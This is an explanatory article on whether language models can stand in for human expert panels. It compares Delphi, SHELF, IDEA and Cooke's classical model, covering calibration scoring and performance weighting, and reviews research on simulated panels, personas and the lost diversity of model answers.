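# When Language Models Can Stand In for Expert Panels in Eliciting Values

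## What an expert panel is asked, and the two meanings of "values"

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting people with relevant knowledge to state what they believe, or what they value, in a usable form. Engineers, regulators and health agencies use it when a decision needs a number that nobody can measure, or can't measure in time. The organisers choose a panel, ask every member the same questions and combine the answers by a set rule. This is slow and expensive, and suitable experts are scarce, so researchers have started to ask whether a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, could answer instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 specialists where some participants worried about how little evidence supports such simulated experts, but there was also strong interest in finding out whether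 they work.

Whether a language model can stand in for an expert panel depends on what the panel has to supply, and the word "values" is ambiguous. An engineer who elicits values wants numbers, such as a river's peak flow, while a health ministry wants to know what people care about and how much. Panels supply both, sometimes within a single score.

### A dike and a disability weight

Dutch engineers often have the impression that the country's legal instruments for flood-risk analysis overstate how likely some flood defences are to fail. Rongen, Morales Napoles and Kok (2022), in *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system*, asked a panel of experts what discharge (the volume of water passing per second) would make at least one dike along the Dutch Rhine fail. From the answers they derived failure probabilities between 1 in 30 and 1 in 17,000 a year. They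 also had the experts correct the results of existing models, but this mostly produced implausibly high probabilities, because the experts answered more cautiously when they had to give detailed estimates without clear reference values. Nobody knows the true probability, and nobody can check a figure like 1 in 17,000 a year by waiting. But it is a factual quantity, meaning that it has a true value that does not depend on what anybody wants.

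The other panel was part of the Global Burden of Disease study, which in 1996 set out to measure the world's ill health in a single unit, the disability-adjusted life year. Each unit is a year of healthy life lost, either to early death or to living in poor health. Adding the two kinds of loss together requires judging, for example, how bad a year with paraplegia is compared with a year lost to death. Ten health experts made these judgments for 483 health states, giving each a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* (von der Lippe, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2020).

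The experts set a few of the weights by a method called the person trade-off and placed the rest by comparison. *Burden of disease resulting from chronic mountain sickness* later used the person trade-off with a panel of nine, asking how many people with a given form of the illness would have to return to perfect health for one year to bring the same social benefit as 1,000 healthy people living for one year. An answer of 2,000 implies a weight of 1,000/2,000, or 0.5, and an answer of 10,000 implies a weight of 0.1.

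No instrument could measure a disability weight, because it is a value judgement, a statement of what is good, right or more important. *The Global Burden of Disease concept*, a chapter of a World Health Organization guide, explains that a weight of 0.57 for paraplegia means that society would on average rather someone lived three years with paraplegia and then died (3 × 0.57, or about 1.7 healthy years lost) than lived one year in good health and then died (2 healthy years lost). It does not mean that the person is half dead or worth less to society.

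### Scores that contain both

The burden of a disease among the living is calculated by multiplying the number of new cases by the disability weight and the average duration in years. Cases and duration are facts, but the weight is a value judgement that affects the total just as much.

*Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) collected the weights that different panels had set. The ten experts of 1996 gave paraplegia 0.725, so 1,000 new untreated cases lasting ten years each would count as 7,250 healthy years lost. A Dutch panel of 38 medical experts gave it 0.57 a year later, which would make the same cases count as 5,700. A survey of the general public published in 2012 produced 0.440, or 4,400 years. (The public's weight for treated paraplegia was only 0.047.) Some of the gap comes from how the organisers described the condition and worded the question,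 so not all of it reflects disagreement between doctors and the public.

The early burden studies also made other judgements. They gave more weight to a year of a young adult's life than to a year of an infant's or an old person's, and they discounted future years by 3% a year. The study dropped both practices from its 2010 edition after critics attacked the assumptions behind them, though von der Lippe and colleagues note that national studies still commonly use them.

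Flood risk has the same structure. A risk score multiplies the probability of a failure by the harm it would do, and any measure of harm that covers both deaths and ruined houses has to weight one against the other. Safety standards also combine facts and values. The strictest Dutch standard allows for an event once in 100,000 years. Applying it requires a factual estimate of how often a dike will fail, but the acceptable frequency is a value judgement. Anyone judging a human or simulated panel has to separate the factual and value parts of the score before assessing the panel's answers.

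### What an answer can be checked against

A factual estimate can be right or wrong, so an organiser can score it against the truth. When the truth about the main question is out of reach, the organiser can score experts on related questions instead. In *Using the classical model for structured expert judgment to estimate extremes*, Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok (2024) wanted to estimate the size of a once-in-1,000-years flood on the river Meuse. The model that Dutch authorities relied on had never produced, in 50,000 simulated years, a summer discharge as large as the real one of July 2021. Seven experts estimated the 1,000-year discharge for ten tributaries. They also estimated the 10-year discharge for each, which the organisers could work out from gauge records that the experts had not seen. Questions whose answers are known to the organisers but not to the experts are called seed questions.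 The method assumes that experts who do well on the 10-year discharges deserve more trust on the 1,000-year ones.

Nobody can write a seed question for a disability weight, because no organiser has a true answer to test the panel against. This holds even if moral questions do have true answers, as some philosophers believe. An organiser can check whether a weight matches the values of the relevant people, but someone must first say who those people are.

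*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012), which reports the public survey, describes three groups who could be asked. Health professionals know many conditions and can compare them. Patients know their own condition best but others less well, and many adapt to a chronic illness, so their answers may understate the loss. The general public has a democratic claim to be asked, because the weights inform public policy. Salomon and colleagues surveyed mainly the public, with about 30,000 respondents, and their weights correlated at 0.70 with the old ones. Smaller comparisons found less agreement. Haagsma and colleagues cite a study in Zimbabwe where health professionals' and ordinary people's rankings correlated at only 0.32, and one in Burkina Faso where medical experts rated five of nine conditions as significantly less severe than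 the public did.

The right answer can also change when the facts do not. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether the health service should fund a treatment, and it uses a set of valuations from the public to convert patients' questionnaire answers into a quality-of-life score. NICE judged that its old set, based on data collected in the early 1990s, was unlikely to reflect what people now prefer, and it confirmed a replacement on 27 August 2026. Lamb (2026), writing for the drug industry's trade body in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that medicines that extend life tend to look more cost-effective under the new set and those that only improve quality of life tend to look less so, although the medicines work as they did before. The wording of the question also matters. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*,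 from a health-economics research group, points out that people may well answer differently when asked about their own health than when asked how the health system should spend its money.

A more demanding standard is the views the relevant people would hold after reflection, for instance after learning how patients adapt to paraplegia and hearing from those who disagree. Testing an answer against this standard requires informing people, letting them argue, and asking them again. The result will depend somewhat on what information they saw and who else took part.

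### Accuracy, calibration and disagreement

Accuracy is how close an estimate is to the truth. If an expert's best guess for a tributary's 10-year discharge is 400 cubic metres per second and the recorded value is 500, the guess is 20% too low.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the Meuse study, each expert gave a 5% quantile, a median and a 95% quantile for every question. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. Over ten questions, about nine true answers should fall between the 5% and 95% quantiles, with roughly half of those on each side of the median. Expert D came very close, with one true answer below the interval, five in its lower part, four in its upper part and none above. Most of the others set their ranges too low and too narrow, and the measured discharge was often above their 95% quantile. Only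 two of the seven experts passed the usual calibration threshold.

A calibrated expert can still be inaccurate, because very wide intervals will contain the true value even when the best guess is poor. Organisers therefore also look at informativeness, which is how narrow an expert's distributions are compared with a neutral background range. Expert D was the least informative member of the panel. Expert C was the most informative but had by far the worst calibration.

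None of this applies to a value judgement, which has no known true answer. Disagreement, the spread of answers across a panel, applies to both kinds. Suppose five human panellists set a weight at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and five simulated ones set it at 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. Both panels average 0.5, but the simulated spread is a quarter of the human one, so the disagreement ratio is 0.25.

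The spread of a panel's answers is part of its result. On a factual question, a wide spread signals that the experts are unsure, and a decision-maker can respond by measuring more or by designing for the bad end of the range. Averaging the answers may also help, since errors in opposite directions cancel. On a value question, people may agree on every fact and still want different things, in which case there is no error to cancel. If half a panel sets a weight at 0.2 and the other half at 0.8, the main finding is the split, because the average of 0.5 is a view that no panellist holds.

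Simulated panels can understate how much experts disagree. Shi and Haupt, in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, compared the answers of 277 professional philosophers with those of seven language models simulating them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the philosophers' answers had a variance of 0.071, while the models' answers had variances between 0.020 and 0.040.

### What it means to ask a language model

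A language model takes in text and returns text. Its developers train it on a large collection of writing to continue a passage the way such writing tends to continue, then usually train it further to follow instructions. Prompting it to answer as an expert means including a description of the expert, called a persona, in its input.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a typical way to simulate a panel. It automates the Delphi method, in which panellists answer separately, see feedback on the group's answers and revise their own. One part of the model's input explains this procedure, describes the expert and specifies the form of the reply: a best estimate, a plausible range and reasons. The other part states the quantity to estimate and supplies the evidence. Repeating this with different personas produces the panel. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues,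 2026) describes another approach, in which researchers give the model a real person's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts to predict how that person would respond.

Two human hydrologists may disagree because they have spent their careers on different rivers. Two personas run on the same model share all of its training and differ only in their descriptions. Researchers need to test whether different descriptions can substitute for different career experience.

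### What "stand in" can mean

The claim that a model can stand in for a panel can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

People who say a model can stand in for an expert panel may mean that its answers are as good as the panel's. For a factual quantity, both answers can be judged against the true value. For a value judgement, it is hard to say what "as good" means until someone specifies whose views count, and then the claim becomes that the model can predict those views.

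They may mean that the model predicts what the panel would say. The test is then how closely its answers match those of real panellists, whether or not those answers are correct. A model that perfectly predicted the seven Meuse experts would mostly have underestimated the river's floods, so a model that estimated the floods accurately would have predicted the panel poorly.

Predictions can also be judged at two levels. Aggregate fidelity is how closely a simulated group's average or answer shares match the human group's. Individual fidelity is how closely each simulated respondent matches the particular person it stands for. Suppose Ann and Ben favour a proposal and Carla and Dev oppose it, while the simulated Ann and Ben oppose it and the simulated Carla and Dev favour it. Both groups split 50–50, so aggregate fidelity is perfect, but every individual prediction is wrong. The simulation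 might still suit an agency that needs only the average, but it would badly mislead one that wants to know who will object. Perfect individual fidelity shouldn't be expected, because people do not fully reproduce their own answers when asked again. Hullman and colleagues cite work that therefore scores the simulation against how well the same people repeated their answers two weeks later.

Or they may mean that the model's answer can take the panel's place in a decision. This is partly a question of authority, which a good score cannot settle alone. Jackson and colleagues observe that language models' estimates may match or beat human forecasts in some settings and still meet more scepticism from policymakers, because human expert judgement has an institutional legitimacy that automated systems may lack. A long public record of accurate estimates might eventually be enough to justify using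 a model's answer for the height of a dike; Dutch authorities already take design conditions from a computer model. NICE's manuals, however, call for valuations based on the preferences of a representative sample of the UK population. Even a simulated sample that matched those preferences to the second decimal would only be a forecast of a survey, because nobody in the UK would have been asked.

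## How human expert panels are run and how well they do

The organiser of an expert panel can have the experts exchange reasons until they agree on an answer, or keep them apart and combine their answers with a formula. Delphi and the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) rely mainly on exchanging reasons, Cooke's classical model relies on a formula, and the IDEA protocol uses both. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from questions about factual quantities.

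### Delphi

In a Delphi panel, experts exchange reasons without meeting. The organiser sends every panellist the same questions, and each answers alone and gives reasons. The organiser then circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the panellists may revise their answers. This repeats until the answers settle or no rounds remain. Colson and Cooke (2018) point out in *Expert Elicitation* that if the panel still disagrees, the organiser can average the final answers.

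In a Delphi round, panellists read each argument without knowing whether it came from a professor or a student. This anonymity is a response to well-known problems with meetings. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022) lists several of them. Strong personalities dominate, some experts hide what they think, and the group can end up more extreme or more confident than its members were beforehand. Experts also often struggle to convey knowledge that nobody else in the group has.

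In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of judgments from people who never interacted in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures.

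Agreement also tends to grow from round to round, but this is much weaker evidence that the method works. Panellists may converge because somebody made a good argument or because they dislike being in the minority, and the spread of answers also shrinks if people with unusual views drop out. On a factual question, a later measurement may show whether the panel converged on the truth, but on a value judgement, a narrow final spread could result from either persuasion or conformity.

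### SHELF

In SHELF, the experts meet in a room with a facilitator. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes a session that opens with training in probability and a practice question. The experts then tell each other what they know, what evidence they are using and whether they have a stake in the result. Next, each expert privately writes down a minimum and maximum, then a median, then the lower and upper quartiles. Giving the range first is meant to stop experts from anchoring on a best guess and setting the range too close to it.

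The facilitator fits a probability distribution to each expert's numbers, shows all the distributions to the group and asks about the differences. The group then has to agree on a single distribution. The facilitator tells the experts its implications, such as a one in ten chance of a rate above 40%, and they adjust the distribution until they accept them.

Experts who disagreed at the start may still disagree after the discussion. Under SHELF, they therefore try to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion and seeing all the evidence, and they don't have to give up their own views. This makes agreement easier to reach, but the final distribution may not match what any of the experts believes.

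Williams and colleagues ran a SHELF session with three specialists in motor neurone disease, who were helping to plan a clinical trial. One specialist initially gave very different answers from the other two on four practice questions, the only ones that asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage. Their views moved much closer together when they discussed these questions, so the original disagreement may have been partly about the scale. Averaging their initial answers with a formula would have carried any confusion about the scale into the result.

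Most of the agreed distributions were also narrower than those calculated by formula from the same experts' separate answers. Williams and colleagues note that this could mean the group knew more than its individual members or that it was overconfident.

### IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tried the protocol on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as sea temperatures, river discharge and the catch of coral trout. They wrote to 305 people and randomly split the 76 who completed the first round into eight groups of nine or ten.

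Each participant first investigated the questions alone and gave four numbers for each: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their percentage confidence that the truth lay in that range. Earlier work had found that people are less overconfident when they have to state their own level of confidence. Because these levels differed, the researchers stretched or shrank every range to 80% confidence to make them comparable. For example, if someone gives a best guess of 10 and a range of 6 to 16 with 60% confidence, the distance from the best guess to each end is multiplied by 80/60, which gives a range of about 4.7 to 18.

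For ten days the groups discussed the results by email through a facilitator. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, a survey would count per two-minute tow at a particular reef. One participant changed their best guess from 60 to 0.6. Another, who had been mistaken about which town the reef was near, lowered theirs to 4. The survey later found 0.14, so both had moved closer to the truth, though 4 was still almost 30 times too high.

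The participants then made a second set of private estimates, which the researchers averaged within each group. Participants did not have to reach agreement. Fifty-eight people stayed for this round, and 45 of them changed at least one answer. The exercise took about five weeks from the opening teleconference to the last estimate.

Hemming and colleagues found that pooled group answers almost always beat individual ones, and that the second round improved both. Participants' professional background did not explain who did well. This matters for recruiting panels, because people usually choose experts by experience and reputation. Colson and Cooke (2018) cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of each other correlated with publications and years of experience, but not with performance.

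### Cooke's classical model

If reputation does not identify the best judges, an organiser can test them. Roger Cooke and two colleagues first proposed a way to do this, called the classical model, in 1988. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every question, as on the Meuse panel. Experts who score better on the seed questions get more weight in the answers used for the decision.

Good seed questions are hard to find. They should come from the experts' own field, and organisers often draw them from forthcoming reports and unpublished data. General-knowledge questions don't work. Colson and Cooke report that experts answer them no better than other people do, and that the results do not predict how well an expert will do in their own field.

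Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, sets out the scoring. The three quantiles cut the range of possible values into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into the bins in the shares

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The organiser counts the shares s that actually fell into each bin over N seed questions, and calculates

2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

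where the sum runs over the four bins and an empty bin adds nothing. The result is zero if the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and it grows as they move apart. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by bad luck. For a large number of independent questions, the chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom supplies this probability. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

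Suppose an expert has answered ten seed questions. Three true values fell below the expert's 5% quantile, three between the 5% quantile and the median, two between the median and the 95% quantile, and two above the 95% quantile.

| Where the true value fell | Expected share p | Observed share s | s ln(s/p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.538 |
| 5% quantile to median | 0.45 | 0.3 | −0.122 |
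| Median to 95% quantile | 0.45 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.277 |

The last column adds up to 0.531. Multiplying this by 2N, or 20, gives a statistic of about 10.6. The score is the chance that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 10.6, which is about 0.014, so a calibrated expert would rarely do this badly. Expert D of the Meuse panel gets a statistic of about 1.5 and a score of about 0.68.

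(With only ten questions the chi-square curve is a rough approximation. A simpler test asks how likely a calibrated expert is to have five or more of ten true values outside the 90% intervals, and the answer is 0.002.)

The informativeness score uses the same kind of sum to compare the expert's distribution with a background range. The organiser takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, usually adds 10% at each end, and treats all values in it as equally likely. The expert's probability in each bin replaces s, and the bin's share of the background range replaces p. If the range is 0 to 100, an expert with quantiles of 30, 40 and 60 scores about 0.85, and one with quantiles of 10, 40 and 80 scores about 0.13. The organiser averages these scores over the questions. The true value barely affects the score, so an expert can score highly just by giving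 very narrow intervals.

An expert's weight is calibration times informativeness, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. Suppose the expert in the table has an informativeness of 1.6, and a colleague has a calibration of 0.68 and an informativeness of 0.8. Their weights are about 0.022 and 0.544, so the colleague gets 96% of the total. Calibration affects the weights more because it commonly varies by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while informativeness varies by a factor of about three.

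The procedure sets the cut-off by trying the possible values and keeping the one that gives the pooled distribution the best combined score (again calibration times informativeness). Cooke includes a cut-off because, with it, experts get their best expected score in the long run only if they state what they really believe.

The final step is to average the experts' distributions using these weights. Often very few experts receive any weight. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed in 2018, a single expert received all of it under the standard version of the method. Cooke stresses that zero weight is not a rejection, since the method also drops good experts who would add nothing to the pooled result.

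### How often experts' intervals contain the truth

Studies using the classical model have produced an unusually large record of experts answering questions with known answers, called seed questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collects 49 studies carried out since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Only 140 of the experts, or 26%, had a calibration score above 0.05.

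Colson and Cooke report that in the 33 earliest of these studies, 87 experts scored above 0.05 and 233 did not. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001.

By Cooke's formula, an expert with ten seed questions scores below 0.05 after about four misses (true values outside the 90% interval) if they are all on the same side, and after about five if they are on both sides. Scoring below 0.005 typically takes five or more misses. An expert can also get a low score with few misses by consistently setting the median too high or too low. But if misses were the main cause of these scores, a typical expert's 90% intervals contained the truth only about half the time.

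Some experts are better than others at judging what they don't know. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts could instead be noise, from causes such as tiredness or an unlucky choice of questions. They randomly redistributed each panel's answers 1,000 times, so that a "scrambled expert" had one real expert's answer to the first question, another's to the second and so on. If the differences were only noise, a real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of its scrambled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. They estimate that the differences could still be noise in about a fifth of the panels.

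Pooling experts' distributions corrects much of their individual overconfidence. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) lists the calibration score of each panel's pooled distribution when all experts have equal weight. The score is below 0.05 in only one of the 33 studies, even though most individual experts fall below that threshold. Overconfident experts tend to be overconfident in different places, so the average of their distributions is wide enough to contain the truth. This works only if the experts disagree, so the reduced disagreement among simulated philosophers is a worrying sign for simulated panels in general.

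Averaging experts' judgments also works only if the organiser uses the right method. Suppose one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives an interval from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's and overlaps with neither. Averaging the distributions spreads the probability over both intervals. Organisers often average endpoints because it is easy, as Hemming and colleagues did in their work on the Barrier Reef. In 18 of the 33 studies, averaging quantiles, such as these endpoints, produced a calibration score below 0.05.

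Best guesses also depend on whether the experts' medians or their whole distributions are averaged. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from averaging distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from averaging them with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging distributions instead of medians, and performance weights added a little more.

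### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Weighting experts by performance takes a good deal of extra work. That work looks worthwhile in an in-sample comparison, which scores the pooled distributions on the same seed questions that set the weights. In Colson and Cooke's 2017 paper, performance weights had the better combined score in 32 of the 33 studies, and the score was typically more than three times as high as with equal weights.

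Weighting experts by performance improved the calibration of a panel on invasive species in the American Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions, and their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. The panel scored 0.044 with equal weighting and 0.928 with performance weighting, which kept only two of the nine experts. On the study's target questions, the medians hardly differed between the two methods, but the equal-weight intervals were on average 34% wider.

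This comparison unfairly favors performance weights, because the same seed questions are used to set the weights and to test them. Robert Clemen raised the problem in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights with the rest and scored the result on the question he had removed. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended the test to 28 studies, where performance weights did significantly better, and then to 40, where they found no significant difference.

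Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and he illustrated this with a coin. One expert says that the coin has a 0.8 chance of landing heads, and another says 0.2. Ten tosses give five heads and five tails, so the experts get equal weight and the pooled probability of heads is 0.5. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pooled probability of heads rises to 0.68. This forecast is then scored on the removed tail, to which it gave a probability of only 0.32. Removing a head has the reverse effect. Each removal moves weight towards the expert who gave the removed result the lower probability, and over ten tosses this makes the pooled forecast look about a hundred times worse than it is.

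Because the bias is real, Clemen's result doesn't show that the method fails. A fairer test holds back more questions at once. Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and scored the result on the other 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of 33 studies. They also had the better score in 42 of the 49 studies in the larger collection of Cooke and colleagues, and the chance of at least 42 would be about two in ten million if the two methods were equally good.

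Performance weights did better overall because their distributions were much more informative. In the 33 studies, they were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, which corresponds roughly to intervals half as wide. Their average calibration score in the 49 studies was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. (A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5.)

The advantage of performance weights may also be smaller than it appears. A study with ten seed questions leaves only two for the test, and two questions can't reveal much overconfidence. Colson and Cooke answer that this affects both methods equally. However, the combined score multiplies calibration by informativeness, so when the calibration test is weak, the result depends more on informativeness, which favors performance weights. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on only 20% to 40% of the questions and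 tested on the rest, performance weights scored higher in 19 or 20 of the 33 studies, which could be due to chance. They attribute this to having too few questions to identify the good experts. That is plausible, but a tougher calibration test would produce the same pattern. Cooke, who devised the method, also co-wrote both reviews.

Other critics doubt that ten or so seed questions are enough to set the weights reliably. Williams and colleagues cite Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. But ten questions are enough to identify severely overconfident experts, because calibration varies so widely in real panels. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's.

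Seed questions are often not enough to choose among the good experts. Cooke and colleagues describe a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. They calculated the experts' weights from 13 questions at a time, which can be done in 560 ways. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these, and the weights of seven of them ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which questions were used. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method, but not any particular set of weights.

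The motor neurone study had the same problem. Cooke's method gave no weight to the expert who had trouble with the four questions that asked for figures per 100,000 people. Without those questions, this expert would have had the largest weight of the three experts.

Experts who do well on the seed questions may also do poorly on the question that matters. Dong and colleagues weighted eight steel experts by their answers to nine seed questions. The expert with the highest weight, 0.299, said that less than half of American pig iron goes into basic oxygen furnaces, which was apparently a mistake. The other seven all said that most of it does, but the pooled distribution was still nearly flat. Dong and colleagues suggest that the expert may have known some parts of the industry much better than others. Separate weights for each part would help but would require more seed questions.

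The case for testing experts is stronger than the case for any exact formula for weighting them. Compared with weighting the experts' distributions equally, performance weights add little if the organiser needs only a best guess. They help more if the organiser needs narrow intervals, especially when the panel includes at least one very well-calibrated expert. In the 49 studies, their out-of-sample advantage was a factor of about 2.1 where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and only 1.2 elsewhere. Seed questions are useful even if the organiser weights everyone equally, because the organiser can use them to check whether the pooled answer can be trusted.

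There is much less evidence comparing formulas with discussion. Williams and colleagues had their three specialists answer ten seed questions separately and then again in a SHELF session. For best guesses, Cooke's weights had the smallest squared error (14.7, against 18.8 for SHELF and 26.6 for equal weights). SHELF did best on two scores that measure the accuracy of the whole distribution. Three experts and ten questions are too few to settle which method is better, and SHELF had an advantage because the experts were seeing the questions for the second time.

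### The standard this sets for a substitute

A simulated panel should be compared with the pooled judgment of a human panel, not with perfect calibration, because the pooled judgment is what the decision-maker would otherwise receive. A pooled judgment is much harder to beat than an individual expert's, since about three in four experts fail Cooke's test. Showing that a language model is better calibrated than the average expert is therefore not enough to justify replacing a panel with it.

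Requiring a language model to match a human panel's numbers exactly would be too strict, because a second human panel might not match them either. This standard applies only to factual quantities.

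## How a simulated panel is set up

The organiser of a simulated panel can specify much of what the panellists know and how they differ, which the organiser of a human panel can control only through the choice of experts. The simulated panel can also be rerun with one setup choice changed. Researchers have tested most of these choices, but usually on exam questions, labelling tasks or forecasts rather than in a complete panel.

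### The question and the evidence file

Elaborate wording rarely improves a model's estimates. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked four models 100 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2024, first plainly and then in 37 other ways. They graded the answers by Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227.

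Only two of the 37 variants made a statistically significant difference, and both made the forecasts worse. One of them, an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning, worsened the score by 0.030. With that instruction, the average forecast was 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain question. Asking first how often similar events had happened in the past improved the score by 0.011, but the test was too small to distinguish that gain from noise. A second study added two early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and again found no wording that reliably helped.

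The wording of a question can make a model's answers worse. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that models forecast less accurately when the question was framed as a story, even when they had the same news articles. In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025), asking for growth rates often produced unstable or exaggerated answers. The safest choice is a plain question in the units that the decision needs. If the organiser wants to compare the answers with a human panel's, the wording should also match the human questionnaire.

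The organiser must also decide what evidence to supply. Without any, a panellist has only what the base model learned in training, which stops at a certain date. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025), which simulated a whole panel this way, lists that cutoff among its limitations. An evidence file fixes this but creates two other problems. If it contains the answer to a seed question, the panel's score on that question is worthless. This is a form of leakage, the presence of test answers in a model's prompt or training data. And if every panellist reads the same file, any mistake in it reaches all of them. Human panels often share a briefing too, but their members also know things that are not in it.

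### Named researchers, invented professionals or different models

*AI-Delphi* (Nóbrega, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) proposes three ways to create the panellists. In "Iconic Minds", a model answers as famous people. In "Persona Panel", it answers as invented professionals, each with a detailed profile. In "Digital Oracle", the panellists are different language models.

The researchers ran only the version with well-known people. ChatGPT suggested three people in each of six fields, including the economist Thomas Piketty and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. GPT-4 Turbo then answered a questionnaire on the future of work as all 18 people. The questionnaire came from an earlier human Delphi study and mixed factual quantities, such as world unemployment in 2050, with value judgements, such as how important a guaranteed income is.

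The simulated panel forecast that unemployment would rise from about 12% in 2030 to 22% in 2050, while the human panel forecast a rise from 16% to 24%. Nóbrega and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the two forecasts, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because the forecasts share only three dates and almost any two steadily rising series will correlate strongly. The two panels ranked possible remedies for unemployment in a similar order (a correlation of 0.75), but the simulated panel was more optimistic, rating the remedies' likelihood at an average of 3.60 on a five-point scale, against 2.79 for the human panel.

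One clear advantage of using named people is that the organiser can ask them whether the answers are right. One of the 18 reviewed the answers given in his name and agreed with 85% of them. But he is only one person, and it is easier to agree with a reasonable answer than to give the same one unprompted. The design also limits the panel to people who have published enough for a model to imitate, and their views may have changed since they published.

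*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* used invented professionals, each with a randomly drawn nationality, education, type of experience, field and specialisation. A single model, GPT-4o mini, played all the experts and also the organiser, who wrote new questions after each round. The exercise ran for five rounds, and the whole study was repeated three times to see whether the results were similar. Similar results can still be wrong. Because nobody can ask an invented professional whether the answers are right, they can only be checked with seed questions or a comparison with real experts.

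Using different models avoids both problems, since the panellists don't have to resemble anybody. Its value depends on how much the models really differ.

### What an expert persona changes

Telling a model that it is an expert changes its style more reliably than its accuracy. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions, and a second model scored the answers out of five. With a one-line expert role, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.82, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.72 and accuracy stayed at 4.05. More specialised roles raised depth to as much as 3.92, but accuracy fell to about 4.00. These roles also made the answers longer, with more caveats and technical terms, which may have inflated the depth scores.

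Personas can make models less accurate on questions with a known answer. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested six downloadable models. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. One model correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but got it wrong when it answered as a mathematician. The personas did improve format and tone. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the small model Phi-3 Mini answered 48.0% of medical exam questions correctly when asked directly and 26.5% when told to answer as a practising physician.

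Other tests found smaller effects. In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026), expert roles mostly changed exam accuracy by three points or less, in either direction. Schoenegger and colleagues found that telling a model to answer as a top forecaster changed the Brier score by 0.001, and *Prompting for Policy* (2025) found no significant difference in a set of economic forecasts when it removed the personas. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert personas often helped or made no difference, but that irrelevant details, such as a name, frequently made answers worse, even with the largest models.

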